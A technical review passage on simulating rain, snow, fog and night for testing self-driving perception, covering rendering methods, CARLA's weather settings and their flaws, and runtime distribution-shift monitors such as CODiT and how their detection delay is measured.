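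Thirty-five people rated how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.78, the rendered rain 0.57 and the best earlier method 0.41. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), Tremblay, Halder and colleagues repeated the study with 67 people and added a generative network trained on real photographs to imitate rain. The network's pictures scored 0.68, the physical rendering 0.44 and a combination of the two 0.52. The network made the streets look wet, which the physical method can't do. It also added the reflection of a pole that wasn't there, and it has no setting for the amount of rain.

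In physically rendered rain of 200 mm/h, all six object detectors tested on KITTI lost at least 12 per cent of their clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30 per cent. Segmentation scores on Cityscapes fell further, by almost 60 per cent. One network, ESPNet, lost 85 per cent and fell from the top three to last place.

A comparison with real rain casts doubt on the size of these losses. Tremblay and colleagues ran the YOLOv2 detector on images from nuScenes, the driving dataset also used in RoboDriveVLM, and measured the detector's average precision across object types.

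| Images | Score without rain (%) | Score in rain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real rain, rate unknown | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Physical rendering, 200 mm/h | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| Generative network plus physical rendering, 100 mm/h | 34.6 | 7.5 |

According to Tremblay and colleagues, the real rainy images show no visible falling rain, but they are gloomy and have blurred drops on the lens. The detector still did worse on them than in a simulated cloudburst with visible streaks, so much of the loss in accuracy probably came from effects that the physical method leaves out. When the network added wetness and gloom, the simulated loss was far larger than the real one. The real clear and rainy images show different streets, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy between them. Even so, simulating a physically correct rainfall rate did not produce a realistic loss of accuracy.

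Training on the rendered rain improved performance in real rain. YOLOv2's score rose from 16.3 to 19.7 per cent, a gain that Tremblay and colleagues call "quite modest". Halder and colleagues had reported that segmentation scores rose from 18.7 to 25.6 per cent, but on only 25 rainy images.

### Snow at driving speed

In *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training*, von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann include the vehicle's speed in their snow calculation, because snow looks different from a moving car. The snowfall rate sets the number and size of the flakes. In their example, the car drives at 50 km/h while the flakes fall at 1 metre per second in a crosswind of 1 metre per second. During their default exposure of 16.7 milliseconds, the car advances 23 centimetres and a flake falls less than 2 centimetres, so the flakes smear outwards from the centre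 of the image, most visibly near its edges. From a parked car, the same snow would appear as short, slanted specks.

The program reconstructs the photographed scene in three dimensions before adding snowflakes, so a lorry hides the flakes behind it. The rain renderer of Tremblay and colleagues lacks this step, so it can draw a streak over an object that should hide it. The snow formulas use an average flake mass of 0.2 grams, which anyone reusing them should check. A flake that heavy would melt into a drop 7 millimetres across, so the unit is probably milligrams.

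Von Bernuth and colleagues tested one detector on 468 KITTI images under 69 combinations of snow and fog. Its average precision fell from 70.5 to 3.7 per cent, mostly because of the fog. They photographed real fog for comparison but found no clear pictures with matching light. They also report that tiny errors in the depth map leave obvious bright or dark spots in the simulated fog, which could have contributed to the drop in precision.

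### A-BDD and its graded intensities

*A-BDD* contains 63,700 images, covering seven effects at five intensities each. Its depth maps come from Depth Anything, a network that estimates distance from a single photograph. For dense fog, the program first greys the sky and fades the colours, then adds haze and blur that vary with distance.

The developers trained a weather classifier on real photographs and ran it on the synthetic ones. It classified 99 per cent of the images in the best A-BDD set as fog, compared with at most 43 per cent in any set made with Albumentations. A-BDD's fog therefore shares recognisable features with real fog, but this doesn't show that level 4 has the right density.

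The evidence from training is weaker. Further training on A-BDD's rain streaks raised a segmentation network's score on real rain in ACDC from 50.7 to 52.1 per cent. Training on Albumentations' fog raised it to 51.3 and training on its sun flare to 51.1, so part of the gain had little to do with rain. For each training set, the developers kept the best of 30 training rounds by their score on the real rain images, which makes small gains more likely.

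### Where the fog equation fails

With a single attenuation coefficient β across the whole image, objects always look paler with distance. Real fog drifts in banks, so a car 40 metres away can vanish while another at 60 metres stays visible through a gap. A detection range measured in uniform fog may therefore be too optimistic for patchy fog of the same average density.

The equation also assumes that daylight illuminates the fog evenly, but at night most of the light comes from lamps. If the airlight is 20 and a headlamp with a value of 255 is 50 metres away in fog with β = 0.02, the equation dims the lamp to 106 and leaves its outline sharp. Real fog spreads the light into a glow that covers nearby objects. *SynFog* (2024) compared the standard model with photographs from a fog chamber, where the experimenters also recreated night with lamps and black cloth. As the fog thickened, the model's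 colour values did not follow the trend in the photographs, while those from a fuller simulation of the light and camera did.

Depth errors do most harm at the edges of objects. If a few pixels on the outline of a pedestrian in a dark coat 10 metres away are assigned the depth of a wall 50 metres away, the equation gives them a value of 148 instead of 85. The pedestrian has a pale rim that real fog would not produce. A detector can learn to rely on such rims during training, or fail because of them in a test.

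The equation also barely softens the hard shadows in sunny photographs. If a shadow 10 metres away is 70 grey levels darker than the road around it, simulated fog with β = 0.02 still leaves a difference of 57, although the diffuse light in real fog would largely erase the shadow. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) avoids this mismatch with a dataset of the same routes recorded in real fog and in clear but overcast weather.

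### Newer fog and rain simulators

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* keeps the equation but changes how the distances are obtained. Lidar rarely supplies distances for the sky, and a program that filled the gaps placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so the simulated fog left it far too clear. The study's simulator, Clear2Fog, estimates all distances from the photograph with a network called Depth Pro, which places the sky more than 2 kilometres away. Depth Pro's typical error on nearby scenes is 3.9 metres, about twice that of the gap-filling program, but at β = 0.02 an error of that size changes t by only about 8 per cent.

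Clear2Fog also makes the airlight a neutral grey, within a brightness range taken from over 2,000 real foggy images. Earlier methods often sampled the airlight colour from a blue sky, which made the fog bluish. People preferred Clear2Fog's pictures to those of an established method in 93 per cent of 440 side-by-side judgements.

The benefit for detectors was much smaller. With standard settings, training on synthetic fog and then on real fog gave worse results than training on real fog alone. With a tenfold higher learning rate in the second stage, the two-stage training did better, but by at most 1.2 percentage points, and each setting was trained only once. A training set with visibilities from 50 to 300 metres matched the results of one fixed at 150 metres with a quarter fewer images.

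Recent methods for simulating rain use Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds the recorded street as a three-dimensional scene made of many small translucent ellipsoids. *RainyGS* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adds rain to such scenes, from drizzle to downpour. The camera can move through these scenes, so they also allow closed-loop tests.

GSRAIN runs such tests at rainfall rates up to 13 mm/h. At 8.5 mm/h, it places 1,190 drops in each cubic metre, draws streaks within about 3 metres of the camera and adds haze beyond that distance. Its exposure time of 50 milliseconds is 25 times the one Halder and colleagues used for KITTI, so its streaks are much longer and fainter. An image generator makes the scene look wet, but the rainfall rate controls only the streaks and haze.

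Wang and colleagues had the driving system UniAD control the car in these scenes. When another car cut in ahead, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain at 1.2 mm/h, but crashed at 8.5 and 12 mm/h. Even without rain, the minimum time to collision was only 0.11 seconds, so a slight change in steering or speed could have decided the outcome, and the study reports just one result for each rate. When UniAD approached a stationary car, it didn't crash at any rainfall rate, and its safety margin was smallest at 8.5 mm/h rather than at 12.

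## CARLA: weather rendered in a three-dimensional world

The methods described so far all start from a recording of a real street. CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, instead uses a virtual camera to take pictures of three-dimensional models of roads, houses, vehicles and pedestrians. The simulator is open source and runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The Computer Vision Center in Barcelona holds the copyright. A researcher's script, usually in Python, connects to the simulator, places a car with sensors on a map, sets the weather and collects the images.

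CARLA has two parallel release lines. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the move to a newer engine with more realistic lighting. The older line, on Unreal Engine 4.26, continued with release 0.9.16 in September 2025. The same weather setting can produce different images in the two lines, so test reports should include the release number as well as the settings.

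### From a setting to a picture

CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, a source file from the older line, defines fourteen weather settings. The newer line has the same fourteen with the same defaults.

| Setting | Range | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | 0 | Cloud cover and strength of the sunlight |
| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | 0 | Falling rain and drops on the lens |
| Precipitation deposits | 0 to 100 | 0 | Puddles |
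| Wetness | 0 to 100 | 0 | Sheen on wet surfaces |
| Wind intensity | 0 to 100 | 0.35 | Slant of the rain, movement of plants |
| Sun azimuth | 0 to 360° | 0° | Compass direction of the sun |
| Sun altitude | −90 to 90° | 75° | Height of the sun; below 0° is night |
| Fog density | 0 to 100 | 0 | Thickness of the fog |
| Fog distance | 0 m upwards | 0 m | Distance from the camera at which fog begins |
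| Fog falloff | 0 upwards | 0.2 | How quickly fog thins with height |
| Scattering intensity | 0 to 100 | 0 | How strongly lights illuminate the fog |
| Mie scattering scale | 0 to 5 | 0 | Haze from larger particles, such as dust |
| Rayleigh scattering scale | 0 to 2 | 0.0331 | Scattering by air molecules, which turns the sky blue |
| Dust storm | 0 to 100 | 0 | Blowing dust |

CARLA's *Customizing maps* explains that a component named BP_Sky adds light and weather to each map. When a script sends new weather values, the code in CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, part of the 2026 development code for Unreal Engine 5, sets the angle and strength of the sun, then adjusts the clouds, the light from the sky and the fog. It also passes values for puddles and wetness to the materials that cover roads and walls, and starts rain around each camera. The engine then renders the whole scene, so a lorry hides the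 rain behind it and a puddle can reflect a headlamp.

At a cloudiness of 100, the direct sun has about 1 per cent of its clear-sky strength, so hard shadows disappear. The fog equation in the previous section could not remove these shadows from a sunny photograph. CARLA's fog density setting does not dim the sun in this way, so a tester who raises it alone gets fog under full sunshine. The developers tuned the clouds to match real footage, in which a dry overcast sky is nearly white and a rainy one is mid-grey.

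CARLA's fog distance setting controls how far from the camera the fog starts, whereas real fog starts at the lens. According to a comment in the 2026 code, an earlier version treated a value given in metres as centimetres, so a setting of 75 started the fog 75 centimetres from the camera. The same version removed all fog beyond 1 kilometre, which left distant buildings sharp behind a hazy middle ground.

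### Rain around each camera

CARLA's 2026 code fills a box around each camera with falling drops. The box turns with the camera, is 40 metres wide, and reaches from 10 metres behind the camera to 40 metres ahead. Drops on the lens are a separate effect laid over the picture.

In CARLA, the number of drops rises in proportion to the precipitation setting, and every drop falls at about 10 metres per second, so drizzle has the same fast drops as a downpour, but fewer of them. In real rain, according to the drop-size formula in the previous section, doubling the rainfall rate increases the number of drops by only about 16 per cent, and most of the extra water comes from larger drops. Real drops also fall more slowly than CARLA's, and small ones much more slowly.

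CARLA renders no raindrops beyond 40 metres, so the tester has to add the haze of distant rain with the fog setting. In a comment, the developers describe the densest fog at the default scale as too thin to match the haze of heavy rain. When a detector finds a car 100 metres away in CARLA's heaviest rain, the simulated air may therefore be too clear.

CARLA also generates separate raindrops for each camera. On a car with two forward-facing cameras, a streak in the left image has no matching streak in the right one. A system that compares the two images to measure distance, or to discard whatever appears in only one, therefore receives rain with the wrong geometry.

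Some weather settings have had no effect. In an earlier version of CARLA's Unreal Engine 5 code, two parts of the program each divided wetness by 100, turning 90 into 0.009, so roads looked dry at any setting. A tester who raised wetness from 0 to 100 on such a build would have seen no drop in performance and could have mistaken this for robustness to wet roads. Comparing a few images from both ends of the scale would have exposed the fault.

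### Presets that change more than their names suggest

Many scripts use presets, which are named sets of values. The documentation for a Rust CARLA client, *carla 0.14.1* on Docs.rs, reproduces them. Four of the presets show a problem for anyone who compares day with night.

| Preset | Sun altitude | Precipitation | Deposits | Wetness | Fog density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
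| Clear night | −90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Hard rain, noon | 45° | 100 | 90 | 0 | 7 |
| Hard rain, night | −90° | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Switching from CARLA's preset for hard rain at noon to its preset for hard rain at night also makes the fog about 14 times denser and raises wetness from 0 to 100. Darkness may therefore account for only part of any drop in a detector's score. To isolate the effect of darkness, a tester can keep the noon preset and change only the sun's altitude.

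### Night and the light levels behind it

CARLA has had a night mode since release 0.9.8 in March 2020. Night begins when the sun's altitude falls below zero degrees, but in the 2026 code the street lamps switch on slightly earlier, at 0.8 degrees. CARLA's night scenes therefore include lit lamps, which a darkened daytime photograph lacks. How the lamps affect the image depends on every other light level, and the developers set several of those levels for appearance.

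CARLA's code, for example, stops the strength of a setting sun from falling below 5 per cent of its overhead value, although a comment beside it gives the real figure as 0.4 per cent (about 400 lux compared with 100,000). With the default settings, a separate twilight fade overrides this minimum. By the code's formulas, the sun at the horizon then has roughly 40 per cent of its overhead strength, before the engine applies the atmosphere's tint.

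Sunlight in CARLA used to drop from 100,000 lux with the sun 1 degree above the horizon to 5 lux with it half a degree below, so dusk looked like a cut to another scene. The light now fades out by the time the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon. The developers found that using 18 degrees, the astronomical limit of twilight, made most of the night look like dusk.

CARLA's moon gives at least 0.5 lux, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for a real full moon. An earlier value of 200 lux made moonlit streets ten times brighter than lamplit ones. The moon never shines from below 20 degrees, and its disc is four times too wide. At night the code multiplies the light from the sky by at least 10, compared with 1 on a clear day.

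The camera's automatic exposure has a default range of two steps, each a factor of two in brightness, so it can compensate for only a fourfold change in light. Midday sun is several thousand times brighter than a street under lamps. How dark the picture looks therefore depends mainly on the light levels that the developers chose. CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes a grain effect that imitates camera noise but does not link it to darkness.

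Timing can also spoil a night test. Unreal Engine 5 stores calculated light and refreshes it over many frames. After a jump from day to night, one map stayed daylit for 24 seconds, which newer code shortens to about 6. A script that starts recording as soon as it switches to night will therefore save images of daylit buildings labelled "night". In another fault, since corrected by the developers, direct sunlight from a low, moving sun flickered in 12 of 120 frames. Either fault could have triggered an alarm from a runtime monitor even though the weather had not changed.

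### Numbers without units

A precipitation value of 50 gives half as many drops as 100, but nothing in the code ties either value to a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. Fog density has the same problem. A result such as "the detector fails above fog density 40" doesn't give the visibility distance that a driver would have or a weather station would measure.

By contrast, OpenSCENARIO, a file format for describing traffic situations to simulators, specifies weather largely in standard units. The standards organisation ASAM maintains it for the car industry. In version 1.4, ASAM's *Class Weather* defines fog by its visual range, and precipitation by type and intensity. It gives cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky, temperature in kelvin and air pressure in pascals. A test written this way has the same meaning in any simulator that implements the format correctly.

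To run such a test in CARLA, a tester has to convert the visual range into a fog density, and guessing the conversion would make the physical unit meaningless. The tester can instead measure the visibility at a given fog density by setting fog distance to zero and moving a dark board away from the virtual camera until its contrast falls to 5 per cent of the clear-air value. The board's distance from the camera is then the visibility. The result holds only for that CARLA release, fog falloff and camera height. Rain is harder to calibrate because CARLA's drops have the wrong mix of sizes and speeds at every setting.

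### Missing snow

None of the fourteen settings produces snow, and the current code still has no snow option. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image generator to add rain, fog and night to CARLA images, but its snowy images were all edited real photographs because CARLA could not render snow.

Papers are not always clear about which weather CARLA can simulate. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (Cao and Ramezani, 2022) includes snow among the dangerous conditions that CARLA can simulate. But its list of what the simulator can change contains only the sun's position, cloud cover, precipitation and puddles, and its sample pictures show sunshine, clouds, rain and wet roads.

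*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes a possible way around this. In this release, NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer1 model can restyle CARLA's output, including the weather, from a text prompt.

### Rain that researchers rebuilt

Seferian and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Rain*, wanted to train a network that removes rain from a car's camera images. They compared heavy rain in CARLA 0.9.14 with a real photograph and found it unrealistic because CARLA drew thick, dark grey rectangles, while the real streaks were thin and light grey. They edited the rain effect in Unreal Engine and built their own version of the simulator with thinner, lighter streaks.

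They judged the improvement by eye against a single photograph, which is a weak standard for rain. Their finding still matters for other studies that used the original effect. A detector could fail on dark bars that no real rain produces, while a rain-removal network could erase them unusually easily. The 2026 code uses new brightness and opacity settings for the streaks, so the finding about release 0.9.14 may not apply to newer versions.

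### Lidar, radar and tyres

CARLA's weather affects only the cameras. CARLA's *1st. World and client* notes that changing the weather does not affect physics, and Scenic, a system for writing test scenarios, repeats CARLA's statement that precipitation affects only the colour camera. Consistent with this, the 2026 code changes lights, fog, materials, particles and camera effects, but sends nothing to the lidar, radar or tyres.

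CARLA multiplies the intensity of each lidar echo by exp(−ad), where d is the distance to the object and a is the attenuation rate. By default, a is 0.004 per metre whatever the weather, but a tester can raise it by hand. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, light loses about 2 per cent of its intensity per metre, and a lidar pulse travels out and back, so a suitable value for a would be about 0.04. An echo from 50 metres then keeps 14 per cent of its intensity.

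The simulator discards weak lidar echoes at random, but the default settings cap this loss at 40 per cent, even for echoes of zero intensity. The rest still arrive as accurate points. To make the lidar as blind as the real one in the fog chamber described earlier, the tester has to raise both the discard probability and the attenuation rate. The documentation does not mention false echoes from droplets, and the radar has no weather-related setting.

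A system that combines camera and lidar can therefore look safer in CARLA's fog than it would be on the road. The simulated fog degrades the camera image but not the lidar data, so the system can rely on the lidar throughout.

Rain in CARLA does not reduce tyre grip, so the tester has to lower the friction separately. A car braking from 50 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stops in about 12 metres. If rain halves the grip, it needs about 25 metres. Unless the tester changes the friction, the simulated car stops in the same distance on wet and dry roads, and a late detection that would cause a crash on a real wet road can end in a safe stop in the simulation.

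### Pixel edits compared with rendered weather

CARLA can render both clear and rainy streets, so researchers can compare its weather directly with the image edits of Automold and its successors. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Perception in Adverse Weather through Image Augmentation* (2024) made this comparison for semantic segmentation. The study collected 1,200 clear images from ten CARLA towns, with 29 object classes, and another 1,200 with random weather. It trained some networks on clear images with random rain, fog and brightness edits, and others on the images rendered with weather.

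The edits significantly improved segmentation at night in bad weather. But the networks trained on rendered weather had significantly lower losses, a measure of error, in every condition except clear days. The edits therefore recovered only some of the benefit of training on CARLA's weather.

The comparison favours the rendered weather, because the networks trained on it were also tested on weather from the same simulator. If CARLA draws rain as dark bars, a network that has learned to ignore dark bars will do well. The other networks were trained on edited images, which contain a different kind of artificial rain. The result shows that pixel edits are a poor substitute for CARLA's weather, but it doesn't establish which better prepares a network for real weather. The study recommends repeating the experiment with real images.

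### The same drive in every weather

The great advantage of a simulator is that it can repeat the same drive in different weather. Seferian and Yang sent a car along a fixed route in clear weather and again in rain. They advanced the simulation one step at a time, so that each rainy frame had a clear partner from exactly the same position. This gave them 16,000 training pairs from five maps, which no fleet could collect on real roads. They removed all other moving vehicles and turned each traffic light green as the car approached, so the drives contained none of the encounters that matter most for safety. Drives with traffic can be repeated too, since release 0.9.11 introduced a fully deterministic option for the other vehicles, according to CARLA's changelog. Other methods can also use clear CARLA drives as input, including CODiT, which changes the weather gradually.

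The second benefit is exact labels. The engine stores the position of every object, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. For cars and pedestrians within 120 metres, Cao and Ramezani projected the corners of the three-dimensional boxes into the camera image and used a depth map to check whether anything stood in front of the objects. One desktop computer produced the equivalent of the KITTI camera and lidar dataset in 12 hours.

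Labels based on a depth map can include objects that fog hides from the camera. The depth map records solid surfaces but not fog, so a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps a label even when they are invisible in the image, and the detector is penalised for missing them. This may be appropriate in a safety test, because the pedestrian is there and the car should slow down when it cannot see far enough. But it adds the same unavoidable misses to every detector's score, which makes the differences between detectors look smaller when they are compared.

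A simulator also allows closed-loop tests. Frames from the clear and rainy drives then no longer match, because steering errors soon put the car on a different path in the rain. Testers can still start both drives from the same point with the same traffic settings and compare outcomes such as collisions, lane departures and distance to the car ahead.

The tyres grip the simulated road equally well in rain and under a clear sky. If the car leaves its lane only in rain, the cause must therefore lie in the images and the network's response to them. One run in each condition is too few to establish this when the margins are small, as in the near-collision in GSRAIN. Repeating each drive from slightly different starting positions would show whether rain regularly causes the failure or only changed the outcome of one close case.

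## CODiT: clear drives that gradually turn to rain, fog, snow or night

A *runtime monitor* checks a car's sensor data during driving and raises an alarm when the data stops resembling the training data. The car can then slow down, hand control to the driver or rely on other sensors. The alarm has to come before perception fails, so testers need to measure how early it comes. They do this with an *intensity ramp*, a sequence in which fog, rain or darkness grows from nothing to full strength over successive frames. Separate sets of clear and foggy images can show whether a monitor tells the two apart, but not how quickly it reacts, because they don't show the fog starting.

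Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that a system can perform well while conditions gradually worsen and then fail suddenly, just as a loosening bolt holds until it drops out. Checking driving performance alone would give no warning before the failure.

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor on gradual changes in weather and light. They recorded 60 drives in CARLA in clear daytime weather, using 20 to train the monitor, 13 to calibrate its alarm and 27 to test it. They then used Automold to make four versions of each test drive, with gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness. Automold edits the pixels of the recorded images, so the test does not use CARLA's own rain, fog or night. The four versions of each drive show the same streets and traffic, which makes the test less varied than one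 with a separate drive for each recording.

### How CODiT scores a drive

CODiT examines a window of 16 consecutive frames at a time. It applies one of five time transformations to the window: doubling the speed, shuffling the frames, reversing all of them, reversing only the second half or changing nothing. A neural network then predicts which transformation CODiT applied. The network learned this task on clear drives, where buildings grow larger as the car approaches and parked cars move out of view at the sides. It should make larger errors on unfamiliar footage, so CODiT uses the size of the error to measure how unusual the window is.

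To decide whether an error is unusually large, CODiT compares it with the errors on 13 windows, one from each calibration drive. This comparison gives a *conformal p-value*:

p = (number of calibration windows with an error at least as large + 1) / 14

If six of the 13 calibration windows have an error at least as large, p is 7/14, or 0.5. If none does, p is 1/14, or about 0.07, the lowest possible value. A single p-value could therefore never fall below an alarm threshold of 0.05.

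CODiT gets around this by repeating the procedure 20 times, each time with a randomly chosen transformation and a new draw of calibration windows. It combines the results by Fisher's method, which multiplies the n p-values to get a product t and then computes

combined p-value = t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!]

Two p-values of 1/14 combine to 0.032, and twenty of 0.2 combine to about 0.009, although a single 0.2 would not be alarming. CODiT raises an alarm when the combined value falls below a chosen threshold, ε.

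Kaur and colleagues give a proof that the probability of a false alarm on a window from the training distribution is at most ε. The proof treats the 20 p-values as independent, but they all come from the same window, so an odd but harmless window can lower all of them at once. In trials with five p-values and about 2,800 calibration windows, the average false-alarm rate on clear CARLA drives still stayed close to ε. The limit applies to each window separately, so if the car produces 20 windows a second, an ε of 0.05 permits an average of one false alarm every second. The proof also sets no limit on how often CODiT misses bad weather.

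### Detection rates and delay

Kaur and colleagues report three measures. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen clear window gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The study counts clear windows as positives, so the *true negative rate* is the share of altered windows that the monitor flags. *Detection delay* is the number of windows from the first one labelled out-of-distribution to the first alarm.

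The last two measures depend on how many false alarms the tester accepts. According to the text of *CODiT*, the threshold classes 95 per cent of clear windows as normal, but the heading above the true negative rates gives 90 per cent, which would allow twice as many false alarms.

The strongest competitor in most conditions was the monitor from *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021). It uses a β-VAE, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, some of which vary mainly with a single feature such as rain or brightness. The monitor raises an alarm when those numbers leave their usual range.

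| Condition | CODiT: AUROC (%) | CODiT: windows flagged (%) | CODiT: delay (windows) | β-VAE: AUROC (%) | β-VAE: windows flagged (%) | β-VAE: delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.7 | 98.6 | 0.15 | 92.1 | 81.0 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 99.7 | 98.1 | 0 | 41.0 | 2.8 | 19.65 |
| Snow | 96.7 | 86.5 | 0 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 0.33 |
| Night | 98.9 | 94.6 | 1.41 | 95.6 | 71.9 | 4.07 |

A third monitor, based on the apparent motion between frames, reached an AUROC of 75 to 96 per cent but flagged only 0.4 per cent of the night windows. A fourth, which checks how well a network can reconstruct each image, did little better than chance in any condition.

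CODiT missed more than 13 per cent of the snowy windows, but its delay in snow was zero because delay is measured only up to the first alarm. A monitor that flagged the first snowy window and none of the others would have the same delay. A monitor that flags 5 per cent of windows at random would raise its first alarm after 19 windows on average, which is close to the β-VAE's delay in fog.

Some of the averages also seem to leave out drives in which a monitor never raised an alarm. The delays of 27 drives, counted in whole windows, cannot average 19.65, because totals of 530 and 531 windows give averages of 19.63 and 19.67. CODiT's delays are consistent with 27 drives, with totals of 4 windows in rain and 38 at night. A poor monitor looks faster when its missed drives are left out, so a test report should count missed drives separately.

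CODiT's delays are short. A delay of 1.41 windows lasts 0.07 seconds if the camera takes 20 frames a second and each window starts one frame after the last. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in that time. Computing the scores adds a similar delay. Each score takes about 0.003 seconds, so 20 scores take 0.06 seconds unless they are computed in parallel.

### A camera stuck on one image

Kaur and colleagues also simulated a camera that freezes. In each of the 27 clear test drives, they picked a random frame and replaced every later frame with a copy of it. Each image is still a normal view of a clear street, so the two monitors that check frames one by one performed poorly. CODiT did better than the motion-based monitor, the only competitor that also compares frames.

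CODiT can detect the fault because reversing or shuffling 16 identical images leaves the sequence unchanged. The network receives the same input whichever transformation CODiT applied, so on average it can identify the transformation correctly only one time in five.

A car waiting at a red light on an empty street also records almost identical frames. Unless the training and calibration drives include such stops, CODiT may raise an alarm at every red light. Checking the wheel speed would distinguish a stopped car from a faulty camera, since a frozen image from a moving car must be a fault. The fault in the replay test starts suddenly, so the test shows whether a monitor detects it but not how well the monitor handles slow deterioration.

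### Building a ramp

To build a ramp, the tester chooses a schedule, s, that rises from 0 to 1. If the weather starts at frame k₀ and reaches full strength L frames later, a linear schedule sets s = (k − k₀)/L at frame k. The tester then converts s into a setting for the weather program and runs the program on the original clear frame, because editing the previous frame's output would add each effect on top of the last.

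A fog ramp might use β = 0.003 + 0.057s per metre. Visibility is 3/β, so it falls from 1,000 metres to 50 as s rises from 0 to 1. The tester could instead lower visibility by the same number of metres, or the same percentage, in each frame. All three ramps start and end at the same visibility but differ widely in between.

| Share of the ramp completed | β rises linearly | Visibility falls by equal percentages | Visibility falls linearly |
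|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 m | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 25% | 174 m | 473 m | 763 m |
| 50% | 95 m | 224 m | 525 m |
| 75% | 66 m | 106 m | 288 m |
| 100% | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |

Suppose a monitor raises its alarm whenever visibility drops to 200 metres, and the ramp lasts 200 frames. The alarm comes at frame 42 if β rises linearly but at frame 168 if visibility falls linearly, so the delay is four times as long even though the monitor responds to the same fog.

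The delay also depends on where the tester marks the start of the shift. If frames are labelled "out-of-distribution" once visibility drops below 300 metres, the shift begins at frame 25 on the first ramp and frame 147 on the second, and the delays shrink to 17 and 21 frames. This physical threshold therefore removes most of the difference in delay between the schedules. With a threshold of 150 metres, the same alarm would come before the labelled shift on both ramps, and a scoring program might count a useful early warning as a false alarm.

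Kaur and colleagues state that the intensity rises gradually, but they give neither the schedule nor the intensity at which their labels change. The delays they report can be used to rank the four monitors on the same drives, but not to determine the visibility at which CODiT would warn a driver.

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by reporting both the visibility when the alarm sounds and the visibility at which the object detector starts missing cars. If the alarm sounds at 200 metres and the detector starts missing cars at 120, the margin is 80 metres of visibility. How long that margin lasts depends on how quickly the fog thickens. A car can enter a fog bank within seconds, while fog that forms around it may take much longer, so testers should try the monitor on both short and long ramps.

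### Weather or traces of editing

CODiT's near-zero delays may be partly due to how Automold edits images. Automold applies the full blur and darkening even for its lightest rain, and its snow changes the image even at a coefficient of 0, so the first edited frame can differ sharply from the last clear one.

Automold's fog is a particular problem for CODiT, which relies on the order of frames. CODiT's network has learned to follow smooth motion, but the randomly placed fog circles flicker, which could disrupt its predictions before the fog hides anything.

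Darkening is the smoothest of the four effects because it scales lightness continuously and has no random component. CODiT took longest to detect night, which is consistent with sudden jumps and flicker in the other effects triggering earlier alarms. But the difference is little more than one window, and darkness may just be harder to detect.

A few additional drives would help to separate the explanations.

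| Added test drive | What an alarm would suggest |
|---|---|
| Clear weather, with snow at a coefficient of 0 | The monitor reacts to the recipe's change in tones |
| The blur and darkening of the rain recipe, without streaks | The monitor doesn't need rain to raise the alarm |
| Very faint circles that move at random | The monitor reacts to flicker |
| Depth-based fog that thickens smoothly | The monitor can detect fog without flicker |
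| Clear weather with passing clouds | The monitor reacts to harmless changes in light |

The first three drives should produce no more alarms than untouched clear footage. If they produce more, the tester should fix the ramp before measuring delay. For the fourth drive, the useful result is the visibility at the first alarm. If CODiT raises an alarm immediately in Automold's fog, but in smooth fog only when visibility has dropped to 80 metres, its zero delay came mostly from the editing.

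As a further check, CARLA can render the same route while its own fog setting slowly rises. The simulated lighting has to settle first. Real recordings of one route in fog and in clear, overcast weather would be the best test. The monitor would then need to be retrained and recalibrated on real clear footage, because any real street is out-of-distribution for a monitor trained on CARLA.

### Fixed levels and sampled scenes

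Some testers use separate recordings at fixed strengths instead of a gradual change. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) recorded 100 clips of 500 frames each in CARLA, ten at each of ten rain levels from 0 to 0.9. The object detector YOLO was trained on images with up to 10 per cent rain, and anything heavier counted as out-of-distribution. They chose this limit because YOLO's performance began to decline beyond it.

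This gives the label a practical meaning that CODiT's labels lack, because an alarm marks conditions in which perception gets worse. The percentage still has no physical unit, and another object detector might begin to fail at a different level. Clips with constant rain also can't be used to measure how long a monitor takes to detect worsening weather.

Yuhas and Easwaran instead studied the load the monitor puts on a small car computer. Their emergency-braking system brakes when YOLO finds an obstacle or the monitor raises an alarm. Both programs share one graphics processor, so a slow monitor can make YOLO miss its deadline. To score the risk, they multiplied the probability of failing to brake by 3 and added the probability of braking needlessly. At four decisions a second, the lowest risk score was 0.634 without a monitor and 0.210 with one.

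Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3 per cent reduction, but that figure is the difference between the two scores. Relative to the first score, the risk fell by about two thirds. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, as expected from a system that can brake in any rain heavier than its training data. At five decisions a second, they found no combination that worked on their hardware. The calculation treats successive results as independent, although they acknowledge that conditions change little from one image to the next. In steady rain, a monitor that misses one frame will probably miss the next too.

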